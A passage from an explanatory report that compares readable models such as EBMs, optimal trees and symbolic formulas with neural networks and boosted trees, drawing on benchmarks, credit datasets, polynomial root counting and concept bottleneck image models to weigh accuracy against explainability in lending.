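The network is probably better, but the lender can't tell whether the difference is trivial or fairly large. Repeating the test on other random splits helps. Erickson and colleagues scored every model on 30 splits of each small dataset and nine splits of each larger one.

Lenders know whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have, and no choice of data splits can fix this. A test on past borrowers therefore gives little evidence of how accurate a model is for refused applicants, who are the people most likely to challenge a decision.

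### Sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets

Billa and colleagues ran what they believe is the most extensive comparison of readable models so far. They used 137 regression datasets, where the models predict a number, and 79 classification datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. They tested sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, counting a method that does both, such as the EBM, twice. They removed artificial datasets, partly because many come from physics equations and would have favored methods that can reproduce such equations. Each method had up to 50 rounds of tuning and then at most 300 seconds on one processor core to train the final model.

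In regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, for which Billa and colleagues used PySR, was in the next group, with IGANN and polynomial formulas. Decision trees ranked lower, along with linear models and a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases. Ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are, and when Billa and colleagues compared R² values, they found no significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression. This is a strong result for symbolic regression, since a reader can often take in a formula at once, while an EBM has a separate curve for every feature.

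The low rank of single trees isn't surprising, because a tree of depth six, the limit in this study, can predict at most 64 different numbers and must approximate a smooth relationship with steps. Trees also fell further behind when Billa and colleagues removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. If the missing outcomes are the highest ones, no leaf can predict a value that high. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the top three in this test.

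Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets but fell behind other methods as the number of rows grew. Billa and colleagues blame the rule that picks one formula from the Pareto front, because the chosen formulas stayed very short however much data there was. With more data, a longer formula could have captured finer patterns without overfitting, but the rule penalized length too heavily. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the reason, since R² hardly changed when they allowed 900 seconds instead of 300 on ten of the larger datasets. A lender with 100,000 records could pick a longer formula by hand, but would then have to give each applicant a longer explanation.

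Symbolic regression handled large numbers of features better than one might expect. Billa and colleagues attribute this to a preliminary step in which PySR keeps only the most useful features, at most twelve in their tests.

The methods had no stable ranking on classification. EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly, but the scores of the other five methods overlapped heavily. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best method from properties of each dataset, such as its size, the balance between the two outcomes and how much the classes overlap. This worked for regression but not for classification. The one clear pattern was in datasets where a single feature separated the classes well. Logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of the features through the S-shaped curve from the invented network, did relatively better on these, and ordinary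 decision trees did relatively worse.

Most loan decisions are classification problems, so a lender can't look up the best readable method in a ranking and has to try several on its own records. The study used symbolic regression only to predict numbers, so it also gives no direct evidence about formulas for these decisions. The nearest evidence is the test of ECSEL, whose formulas were close to the best method on most classification datasets.

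### Why the optimal trees were slightly less accurate

Billa and colleagues also compared ordinary greedy trees with optimal trees from GOSDT. The optimal trees had far fewer nodes but were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. The accuracy result seems to contradict van der Linden and colleagues, who found that optimal trees were more accurate.

The two studies probably disagree because they controlled tree size differently. Van der Linden and colleagues gave both kinds of tree the same depth limit. In Billa and colleagues' study, GOSDT also had a penalty per leaf, λ, of at least 0.01 and sometimes as much as 0.2. The greedy trees had no such penalty, though each of their leaves had to contain at least 1% of the cases. An optimal search restricted to very small trees can easily be less accurate than a greedy search that may build larger ones.

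The extra training time matters little to a lender, because GOSDT had the same 300-second limit as the other methods and a lender may retrain its model only a few times a year. A smaller tree saves effort every time an applicant or a court has to read it.

### Adding unreadable models

Billa and colleagues compared readable methods with one another, but they included no boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, so their results don't show how much accuracy a readable model loses. IGANN is a network, but its restriction to separate curves makes it readable and limits what it can learn.

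TabArena fills part of this gap. Erickson and colleagues kept 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks after removing duplicates, artificial data, tiny datasets and tasks that people wouldn't normally solve with tabular data. They tried up to 201 settings for each model, and the developers of seven of the 16 models supplied the range of settings for their own model. The experiment took about 15 years of computing time.

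Besides Elo ratings, Erickson and colleagues report how far each model's error is from the lowest error any model achieved on the same dataset:

gap = (model's error − lowest error) / model's error

The error is 1 − AUC for yes-or-no outcomes and the root mean squared error for numbers. For example, if an EBM has an AUC of 0.80 and the best model has 0.83, the errors are 0.20 and 0.17, and the gap is 15%. These are some of the averages over all 51 datasets:

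| Model | Elo rating | Average gap to the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network, tuned and combined | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,475 | 7.8% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 21.0% |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 882 | 31.4% |

"Combined" means the final prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from several versions of the network with different settings. Even this model has a gap of 6.4%, because no model is best on every dataset.

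The Elo ratings imply that CatBoost beats an EBM on about 80% of datasets. Many of these wins are narrow, so the figure exaggerates the EBM's disadvantage. On FICO's home-equity data, the EBM's error is only about 1% above the lowest, but on a NASA dataset of airfoil noise measured in a wind tunnel, it is 45% above. The average gap is 15%, which is far from the gap on either dataset.

TabArena includes neither single trees nor symbolic regression, so the EBM's gap is only a rough guide to what a tree or formula would lose. Even the "tuned" scores come from averaging eight models trained on different parts of the data, so a single EBM might do slightly worse. In classification, Billa and colleagues found that EBMs performed slightly better than trees, which suggests that trees have a somewhat larger gap.

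### Neural networks overtake boosted trees

For several years, researchers thought that boosted trees were better than neural networks on tabular data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux took this for granted in the title of a 2022 paper, *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* If that were still true, a lender might not need to consider neural networks.

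Erickson and colleagues found that CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, still ranked first with ordinary tuning. When they combined versions of each model with different settings, the neural networks RealMLP and TabM took the first two places. They also found that earlier tests, which chose settings on a single validation set, had underestimated every kind of model and favored those that already combine many parts, such as boosted trees.

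On smaller datasets, another kind of network was already ahead. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many tables, in this case artificial ones. A lender doesn't retrain it, but gives it a table of past borrowers and a new applicant's features, and the network calculates the applicant's probability of default. Version 2, which is limited to 10,000 training rows, clearly led on the 33 TabArena datasets it could handle.

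Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the latest version in these comparisons, which handles up to a million rows. With no tuning, it beats tuned and combined versions of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost, the three leading programs for boosted trees, at least 80% of the time on TabArena. A paid version that does more computing for each prediction wins over 93% of the time. On Prior Labs' own benchmark of large datasets, TabPFN-3 also beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. The gap in the table is the distance to the best model, so the EBM's gap must now be larger than 15%.

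TabPFN-3 is also very far from a readable model. Its classification version has 53 million parameters, and each prediction depends on the whole table of past borrowers as well. An applicant could repeat the calculation only if the lender disclosed both the parameters and its customers' records.

For now, a lender has to compare models on its own data to find out which kind does better, because averages across datasets don't predict this. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, tested hundreds of dataset properties to see whether any predicted if networks or tree-based models would do better on TabArena. The properties included size, missing values and the share of categorical features. None was reliably associated with the result once they corrected for the number of properties tested. An earlier study had found that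 size and irregular distributions mattered, and Herre and colleagues acknowledge that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern.

### From AUC to wrong refusals

A difference in AUC is hard to interpret because it doesn't say how many people get the wrong decision. One can estimate this with some assumptions. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 applicants would default, and that the lender sets its limit so that it refuses half of them. Suppose also that the risk scores of defaulters and of other applicants follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of good applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses is then:

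1 − Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.5 gives 50%, since a model that guesses refuses good and bad applicants equally often. An AUC of 0.80 gives about 12%, or 1,050 of the 9,000 good applicants.

TabArena includes four datasets on consumer credit. The AUC values below are for Erickson and colleagues' tuned models, and the last two columns apply the formula, rounded to the nearest ten:

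| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | EBM | Best tuned model | Extra wrong refusals with logistic regression | Extra wrong refusals with an EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 140 | 20 |
| Credit card clients | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 420 | 50 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 190 | 10 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 140 | 120 |

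On the three larger datasets, an EBM would wrongly refuse 10 to 50 more good applicants out of 9,000 than the best model would. The German dataset is too small to conclude much from. Its scores vary by about 0.02 from split to split, which is more than the models differ from each other.

A 2026 credit study of 20,000 applications found a larger gap, with an AUC of 0.734 for logistic regression and 0.792 for a neural network. Under the same assumptions, logistic regression would refuse about 1,700 good applicants and the network about 1,130. The 570 additional people would get clear reasons for their refusal, which they could try to challenge, but the network would have given them the loan.

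That comparison probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because other readable models can perform better than logistic regression. Logistic regression can't represent a risk that rises steeply up to some debt ratio and then levels off unless someone adds that shape by hand. On the credit card data, the EBM closes nearly nine tenths of the gap between logistic regression and the best model. A lender that finds a gap like the one in the 2026 study should try an EBM, an optimal tree and a formula before deciding that it needs a neural network.

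The number of wrong refusals also doesn't show how many are later corrected. If a readable model makes 50 more mistakes but lets many more of the people affected find and correct them, fewer wrong refusals may remain. That depends on how many people challenge their refusals and how many succeed, which none of these benchmarks measure.

### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is often unnecessary

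Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations and, in the same paper, rejects the idea that readable models must be less accurate. Rudin argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit records usually do. Comparisons that show a large gap may be unfair to the readable model. Rudin gives the example of comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

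Rudin also thinks a test on a fixed dataset misses one of the main benefits of readable models. People who can see how a model works may notice that a feature contains errors or that an important one is missing. They can then fix the data and train again, so the readable model may be more accurate by the end of the project. TabArena can't test this, because Erickson and colleagues deliberately left the features as they found them.

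To explain why an accurate simple model should exist at all, Rudin uses the Rashomon set. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and Breiman was the first to apply it to models. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the loss of model f on the data, and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. For a small margin ε, the Rashomon set is:

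R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The Rashomon set of a model class F contains every model in F that is almost as good as the best one. The 528 near-optimal trees that Babbar and colleagues found on the FICO data are an example where F contains only small trees. Rudin's argument requires a much broader F that includes both simple and complex models.

The argument is that when data is limited, many models with different structures will fit it almost equally well, so the set of such models, called the Rashomon set, is often large. A large and varied set is likely to include at least one model that is readable as well as accurate.

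A large set makes it plausible that a simple model is in it but doesn't prove it, because the set could contain billions of deep networks and not a single tree with eight leaves. Someone still has to search for the readable model. Optimal-tree programs can settle the question for decision trees. If the best tree with eight leaves has a loss above L(f*) + ε, no tree of that size is in the set.

### The recidivism and FICO cases

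Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and it may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues had developed CORELS, a forerunner of GOSDT that searches for an optimal list of rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, it produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for:

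- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, with both right in roughly two thirds of cases.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts gained little accuracy by using a secret score. It is weaker evidence about how much accuracy readable models lose in general, because COMPAS may be a mediocre model. Nobody outside the company knows how carefully its developers tuned it. A fair test would also have compared the rules with tuned boosted trees and neural networks on the same data splits.

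The FICO case comes closer to that standard. In 2018, FICO and several universities held a contest to build an unreadable model of FICO's home-equity data and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University decided the unreadable model was unnecessary. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin (2019) recall that the accuracies of all the methods the team tried, from linear models to deep networks, were within 1% of each other, less than the margin of error. The team submitted a model made of small parts that a person can read separately, and FICO gave it a special award.

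### Comparing the argument with recent results

The FICO result has held up. The contest used the data in the first row of the credit table, where the EBM's AUC is 0.799 and the best network's is 0.801. With ε set at 0.005, the EBM is in the Rashomon set and logistic regression, at 0.786, is not. Seven years of progress in neural networks had therefore not produced a clear advantage over a good readable model on this dataset, although it had on others.

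The airfoil data are a clear counterexample. The tuned EBM's typical error is 1.96 decibels, compared with 1.33 for CatBoost and 1.11 for TabPFN v2. No reasonable ε would put the EBM in the same set as TabPFN. On a protein-structure dataset, the EBM's error is 4.23, compared with 3.06 for the best tuned network. A short formula might still do better than the EBM on such problems, but TabArena doesn't test symbolic regression.

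Results on a dataset closer to lending should also worry supporters of Rudin's argument. The dataset contains financial figures for 5,910 Polish companies, and the models predict which will go bankrupt. The EBM had an AUC of 0.962 and CatBoost 0.961, so a researcher with only these two would have concluded that choosing a readable model loses no accuracy. But TabPFN v2 reached 0.979, so its error (1 − AUC) was 45% lower than the EBM's.

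Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set therefore depends on which models people have tried. A better model lowers L(f*), and readable models that used to be within the margin may drop out. A lender can't permanently establish that its tree sacrifices no accuracy, and should repeat the comparison when much stronger models appear. Rudin could reply that someone who studied the EBM's curves might have found better features for the bankruptcy data and closed the gap, which is possible but would have to be demonstrated.

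### Noise that limits every model

Readable models seem to do best when the features leave much of the outcome unexplained. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later events, such as illness or job loss, that no application form records. Two applicants with identical features can have different outcomes, but every model has to give them the same prediction.

Suppose that 60% of applicants have a debt ratio of at most 0.40 and a 10% chance of default, and that the rest have a 40% chance. If no other feature helps predict default, the highest possible AUC is 0.71. A tree that only checks whether the debt ratio is above 0.40 reaches this limit, so no neural network can do better, however large it is. No model can be right more than 78% of the time either, because most people repay even in the riskier group.

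The FICO data may be close to such a limit. Twelve of the tuned models in TabArena, including boosted trees, several kinds of network and the EBM, have AUC values between 0.792 and 0.801. Such different methods would be unlikely to score so similarly if the data still held much information that none of them used. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) reports an accuracy of 75.35% for the network on a cleaned version of the same data, so it misclassifies about one borrower in four.

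Agreement among models doesn't prove that they have reached the limit, though. The bankruptcy data also seemed to have a limit, at an AUC of about 0.96 or 0.97, until TabPFN v2 exceeded it. Airfoil noise, by contrast, follows physical laws and is measured precisely, so little of the outcome is random and a more flexible model can keep improving.

Noise also affects applicants. If the best possible model is wrong about a quarter of borrowers, the lender will refuse many applicants who would have repaid, whichever model it uses. Replacing a tree with a network would correct few of these mistakes. Information the lender doesn't have could correct more, such as proof that an old debt resulted from an illness that is now over, which often only the applicant can supply.

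## Problems on which trees and formulas fall behind neural networks

Trees and formulas do well on credit records partly because people have already chosen meaningful columns. A high debt ratio, for example, is a warning sign by itself. In other problems no single input means much, and the answer depends on a combination of many inputs. Each split in a tree tests one input, so a tree may need an enormous number of splits to capture the combination. A formula can combine inputs directly, but the search has to find the right combination first. Each unit in a neural network adds up many inputs, which gives networks a large advantage on some of these problems.

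### Comparing two features

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" whenever x₁ is greater than x₂. If the cases are plotted as points in a square, the diagonal separates "yes" from "no". Every question in a tree cuts the square along a vertical or horizontal line, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

Let the tree cut x₁ into k columns of equal width. In each column it then asks whether x₂ is below the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. This produces 2k leaves. The tree is wrong in two small triangles per column, between its step and the diagonal. The short sides of each triangle are 1/(2k) long, so its area is 1/(8k²), and the total error is:

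k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

A tree needs 25 columns and 50 leaves to reduce its error to 1%, and 500 leaves to reduce it to 0.1%. The formula x₁ − x₂ has three symbols and makes no errors if a result above zero is read as "yes".

The invented lender would have this problem if its records listed the credit available and the credit used but not the debt ratio. The limit of 0.40 would be a sloping line, and the tree would need a staircase to follow it. One leaf might refuse people who have between 9,000 and 10,000 of available credit and have used more than 3,800. It would refuse someone who has used 3,850 out of 9,900, even though the ratio is only 0.39. Dividing credit used by credit available before training replaces the staircase with a single question.

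### Odd or even

A tree can grow much faster when more features interact. Suppose each case has n features recorded as 1 or 0, and the answer is "yes" when the number of ones is odd. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so if the path to a leaf skipped a feature, cases with both answers would end up in that leaf. A tree without errors must therefore test every feature on every path, which takes 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,024 for 10 features and more than a million for 20.

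The earlier example with features A, B and C was this problem with n = 2, plus a weakly predictive third feature. A greedy program failed on it, but an optimal search succeeded. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) also found that exact search beat greedy methods on the MONK problems, three test problems of a similar kind. But no search can solve the original problem with fewer than 2ⁿ leaves.

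For n features, a network needs only n units of the kind used in the invented loan network. If s is the number of ones, the units compute s, s − 1, s − 2 and so on, and output zero when the result is negative. The network then adds these outputs with weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. If three of four features are ones, the units output 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1, which means odd. With two ones, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, which means even. For 20 features, this network has 20 units and 440 weights and constants.

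A formula can also be fairly compact. In the product (1 − 2x₁) × (1 − 2x₂) × …, each factor is −1 if its feature is 1 and 1 if its feature is 0, so the result is −1 exactly when the number of ones is odd. With 20 features the formula has 119 symbols. It is hard to find because a product of 19 of the 20 factors predicts no better than guessing, so a search that improves formulas step by step gets no sign that it is close. Training can fail to find the weights of the small network for much the same reason.

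### Sharp edges that a network can only approximate

Trees can also have an advantage over neural networks when the output must jump suddenly. Each leaf of a tree covers a box, such as all applicants with a debt ratio above 0.40 and an income below 30,000, and the tree's output jumps at the edges. The output of an ordinary network changes continuously, so it can only approximate a jump with a very steep change. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studied how closely networks with a single layer of units can do this.

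Kumar measures complexity by Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight with which a network of this kind, given unlimited units, can produce a given output. For one feature and an output that is flat at both ends, this is the sum of the sizes of all changes in slope. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 between debt ratios of 0.40 and 0.41. The slope goes from 0 to 100 and back to 0, a total change of 200. If the output rises over a range of only 0.001, the total is 2,000, and for a jump it is infinite.

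Kumar proves that the complexity of a tree's boxes is infinite for any number of features, so a one-layer network with a limit on its weights can't match the tree's output arbitrarily closely. Replacing each jump with a short ramp generally leaves the complexity infinite when there are two or more features. Blurring the whole box with a bell curve makes the complexity finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

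Copying the tree's decisions is much easier than copying its output. Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that equals 1 inside the box and is lower outside it, so a cutoff at 1 reproduces the tree's decisions exactly. A lender that used the score only to approve or refuse applicants would lose nothing. If it also set interest rates from the score, it would treat people just outside the box almost like people inside it. The limit on networks applies to those with one layer and bounded weights, and Kumar notes that more layers or larger weights could avoid it. The limit on trees in the odd-or-even problem is more serious because no tree can avoid it.

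### Counting the real roots of a polynomial

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tested what happens when models get only raw numbers and have to find the right combination themselves. Their 2026 paper, *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, uses quintic polynomials, which have the form:

p(x) = x⁵ + Ax⁴ + Bx³ + Cx² + Dx + E

A real root of a polynomial p is an ordinary number x at which p(x) = 0. A quintic has one, three or five real roots, and no single coefficient determines how many. No general formula gives the roots using only arithmetic and root signs, but in 1829 Sturm published an exact method for counting the real ones.

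Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub generated 40,000 quintics with coefficients between −10 and 10 and trained models to predict the number of real roots. They compared networks and trees using five-fold cross-validation, repeated with 20 random starting points. Given only the coefficients, the network had a balanced accuracy of 84.3% and the tree 59.9%, compared with 33% for guessing. Symbolic regression with PySR reached 53.5%, which the paper labels only as "accuracy".

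The tree's small size doesn't explain most of the gap. In a preliminary test with fewer repetitions, two much larger models still scored about 20 points below the network, with gradient-boosted trees at 63.3% and a random forest at 62.5%.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub then calculated 63 additional features based on classical theory. The most useful one, which they call Crit8, comes from the polynomial's critical points, where its curve is flat. They evaluated the polynomial at these points from left to right and counted how often the sign changed. Each change means the curve crosses zero between those two points.

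For example, x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x has real roots at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Its critical points are at about −1.64, −0.54, 0.54 and 1.64, where its values are 3.63, −1.42, 1.42 and −3.63. The sign changes three times, so three real roots lie between the critical points, and the other two lie outside them.

With this feature, the tree's balanced accuracy rose from 59.9% to 84.2%, about the same as the network's score from raw coefficients. The network also improved, to 89.9%. Adding this one feature closed most of the gap between the two models, but it required knowing which feature to add.

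### Results for simpler polynomials

The same approach worked better on polynomials of lower degree, where the theory provides short tests. For the quadratic ax² + bx + c, the roots are real when b² is at least 4ac. Given the ratio b²/(ac), the tree learned a threshold close to 4 and made no errors. For cubics, it learned a threshold of 3.999 for a similar ratio, close to the exact value of 4.

| Degree | Network, coefficients only | Symbolic regression, coefficients only | Tree with added features |
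|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 47.3% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 84.3% | 53.5% | 84.2% |

Symbolic regression found the exact quadratic test in two of five attempts. Its cubic formulas were accurate but complicated, and for quartics it produced simple linear formulas that performed badly.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub fixed the search depth, the operators and the computing time in advance, and acknowledge that a larger search might do better. But more computing may not be enough for quintics. The discriminant, the higher-degree counterpart of b² − 4ac, has 59 terms for a general quintic, far more than PySR's default limit of 30 symbols allows. Even its sign only separates quintics with three real roots from those with one or five. A short, exact formula in the coefficients may not exist.

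The trees with added features also held up better on unfamiliar data. When Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub made the coefficients up to ten times larger than in training, trees that used exact tests stayed at 100% for degrees two to four, while the network's score on quartics fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. The trees needed 50 to 100 examples to become nearly perfect, and the networks needed thousands. The comparison favors the trees, because they received the solution as an input. But the network's drop suggests that it had learned an approximation that works within the range of its training data rather than the underlying rule.

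### A tree that imitates the network

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub also tried to extract a readable rule from a network. They trained a network on the added features, then trained a surrogate tree to reproduce the network's predictions on the training data. The tree matched the network's answer on 98.9% of new polynomials. Its balanced accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 87.0% for the network. This gap can be larger than the 1.1% disagreement because a rare class counts for a third of balanced accuracy.

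Crit8 accounted for 97.5% of the importance of all features in the surrogate tree. The published rule is:

- no sign changes: one real root
- one sign change: three real roots
- two or more sign changes: five real roots

This rule is short enough to check by hand, and it contains a mistake. Five different real roots produce three sign changes, as in the example above, while two sign changes mean three real roots. For instance, x⁵ + x⁴ − 5.9x³ − 4.3x² + 8.2x has real roots only at 0, 1 and 2. Its values at the critical points are negative, negative, positive and negative, which is two sign changes, but the rule predicts five real roots. Requiring three sign changes to predict five roots would correct such cases. One sign change is ambiguous, because the polynomial may have one real root or three. Including the polynomial's signs far to the left and far to the right would make the count exact.

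Other results in the study also suggest that trees could have done better. The added features included eight from Sturm's method. If computed correctly, these give the exact number of real roots, so a tree using them should be almost perfect, but it scored only 62.1%. A tree trained directly on all 63 features scored 68.2%, well below one that had only the features based on critical points. The features may have been miscalculated or the trees poorly trained, so a tree can probably score higher than 84% here.

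The imitation experiment doesn't show what the network learned from raw coefficients, because the imitated network had Crit8 as an input. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub suggest that a network without Crit8 may have learned something similar to it, since adding Crit8 helped the network much less than it helped the tree. But they did not examine the network's internal calculations, and its failures on larger coefficients suggest that it learned something less exact.

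### Images, sound and text

Pixels, sound samples and words pose the same problem as the coefficients, on a much larger scale. A color photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and one second of speech recorded at a common rate contains 16,000. Shifting a bird slightly to the left in a photo changes many of the numbers, so a question about the brightness of one pixel is nearly useless for identifying the species. In text, "late" may describe a payment or a train, depending on the words around it.

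Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that trees cannot compete with neural networks on images and language because each split tests only one feature. They explain that swapping two columns of an ordinary table loses no information, but swapping pixels or words destroys the arrangement that gives them meaning. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *Making decision trees accurate again*, report that trees were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than networks at classifying images, with the largest gap on a dataset with 200 kinds of object.

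### Putting a tree at the end of a network

One compromise is to let a network process the image and use a tree only for the last step. Wan and colleagues call their version a neural-backed decision tree. The last layer of an image network normally has one list of weights for each class, and the network picks the class whose weights best match the image. Wan and colleagues group classes with similar weights, then group those groups, until all the classes are leaves of one tree. They retrain the network to choose the correct branch at each split. For a photo of a dog, the model outputs "animal", "chordate", "carnivore" and finally "dog".

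On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this model was 75.3% accurate, within two percentage points of an ordinary network and about 14 points better than the best earlier tree-based method. The path through the tree can also be informative when the final answer can't be right. For example, a model trained without images of zebras still classified one as an animal and a hoofed animal.

But a person can't read the tree's questions the way they can read "Is the debt ratio at most 0.40?", because each one compares the image with long lists of weights. Wan and colleagues name the branches afterwards, using WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find what the classes below each branch have in common. On ImageNet this works only for some branches. They also found that the choices depended on context, shape and color as well as the type of object. A name like "Animal" may therefore fit most images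 in a branch without being the reason a particular image went there.

### Deciding from named concepts

Concept bottleneck models are designed to make the questions readable as well. A network first estimates whether an image has certain named properties, such as a striped chest or a white throat. A simpler model then predicts the species from those estimates alone. If the simpler model is a tree, its input is again a table, with one column per property.

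Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, had a language model write the concepts. They use CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a phrase, and arrange the classes in a tree. At each branching point, the model combines the scores for a small set of phrases to choose a branch. The table compares this with applying a single linear layer to everything CLIP extracts from the image, without concepts:

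| Dataset | CLIP without concepts | Tree with written concepts | Tree with random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, common objects and animals | 94.6% | 91.6% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100, a larger set of classes | 77.5% | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| UCF-101, human actions | 95.0% | 84.6% | 72.8% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 71.7% | 65.7% | 47.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 75.3% | 70.8% | 64.9% |

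The readable version loses between 3 and 10 points of accuracy because its set of concepts is limited. The tree itself seems to reduce accuracy very little. When Wang and Paschke kept the tree but removed the concepts, accuracy returned to within a point of the linear layer's.

The last column is more worrying, because the tree was still right about three quarters of the time on CIFAR-10 when its concepts were random dictionary phrases that describe nothing relevant. An ordinary concept bottleneck, which uses all its concepts at once, reached 89.2% with random phrases and only about 91% with meaningful ones. Scores for enough phrases, even irrelevant ones, carry much of the information in the image, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts as their names suggest. The tree reduces the problem by using fewer concepts per decision, about 7 on CIFAR-10 instead of 57.

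Other recent methods come closer to the accuracy of an ordinary network. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extracts thousands of recurring patterns, or concepts, from a network instead of starting from a list of names. It adds them to a readable model one at a time, each time choosing a concept that helps explain where that model still differs from a more complex one. The final model is a weighted sum of the selected concepts. On six image datasets, it matched or came close to the complex model with an average of 145 concepts. On text, about 94 concepts were enough to classify news articles with a balanced accuracy of 90.4%, and 100 concepts classified sentences from medical abstracts with 76.0%. Both results were within 0.2 points of the complex model.

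A weighted sum of 100 concepts is still a lot to explain, though easy cases need far fewer. The model recognized a gorilla with 90% confidence using two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

### Passing difficult cases to the network

Schwartz and colleagues use a real decision tree on the concepts and let it pass some cases to an unreadable network. Each leaf either gives an answer or passes on all its cases. They add a fixed penalty for each case passed on, so the tree does this only where the network is clearly better. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf, where the tree would make 20 errors and the network 8. With a penalty of 0.1 errors per case, passing them on gives a total of 8 + 10 = 18, which is below 20, so the leaf passes them on. With a penalty of 0.15, the total is 23 and the tree keeps them.

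On the bird images, a tree of depth eight with 112 concepts classified 57% of cases and passed the other 43% to the network. Together, the tree and the network were as accurate as a concept bottleneck whose second stage was a network with about 60,000 weights. Anyone can see from the tree which cases it passed on, but there is no readable reason for the network's answers to them. These cases may well include many of the borderline ones that people would want to challenge.

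### What the concept detector responds to

Even when the tree gives an answer, a reader can follow only part of the calculation. The tree may assign a bird to a certain species because its chest is striped, but a neural network classified the chest as striped. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated what networks that detect such features respond to.

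The best classifier trained on the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each bird image identified the species in only 37.5% of cases, while popular concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. The annotations contain errors, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the gap suggests that the bottleneck models get much of their information from something other than these concepts.

This is partly because researchers usually train the detectors by giving every image of a species the same list of concepts, including ones that aren't visible in a particular photo. These lists agree with annotators' judgments of individual images only 82% of the time. A detector can therefore do well by recognizing the species and filling in its usual concepts, although the model is supposed to detect the concepts first and use them to identify the species.

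Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting each detector to small patches of the image. The accuracy of species predictions made from the concept scores dropped from 72% to 43%. Even then, detectors trained with the usual labels often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. In a widely used variant that keeps extra hidden information alongside each concept, blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

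Rudin warned about this kind of misleading explanation, which also makes corrections unreliable. If the score for "striped chest" reflects the shape of the head, a person who corrects the score after looking at the chest changes a number that the rest of the model uses as information about the head.

One practical advantage of concepts over raw pixels is that a person can compare them with the image. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested how well this works with 705 participants, using models with six concepts. Participants had to recognize fraudulent emails in one study and tell two species of sparrow apart in the other. Some participants could change the detected concepts and see how the prediction changed.

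In the bird study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Participants classified 83% of the birds correctly with adjustable concepts, 79% when they saw only the model's prediction and 73% without help. The difference between 83% and 79% was not statistically significant unless Bogani and colleagues excluded those who never changed a concept. Refused applicants might look harder for mistakes because they have more at stake, but they would have the same difficulty with vague concepts.

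### Who can supply the missing features

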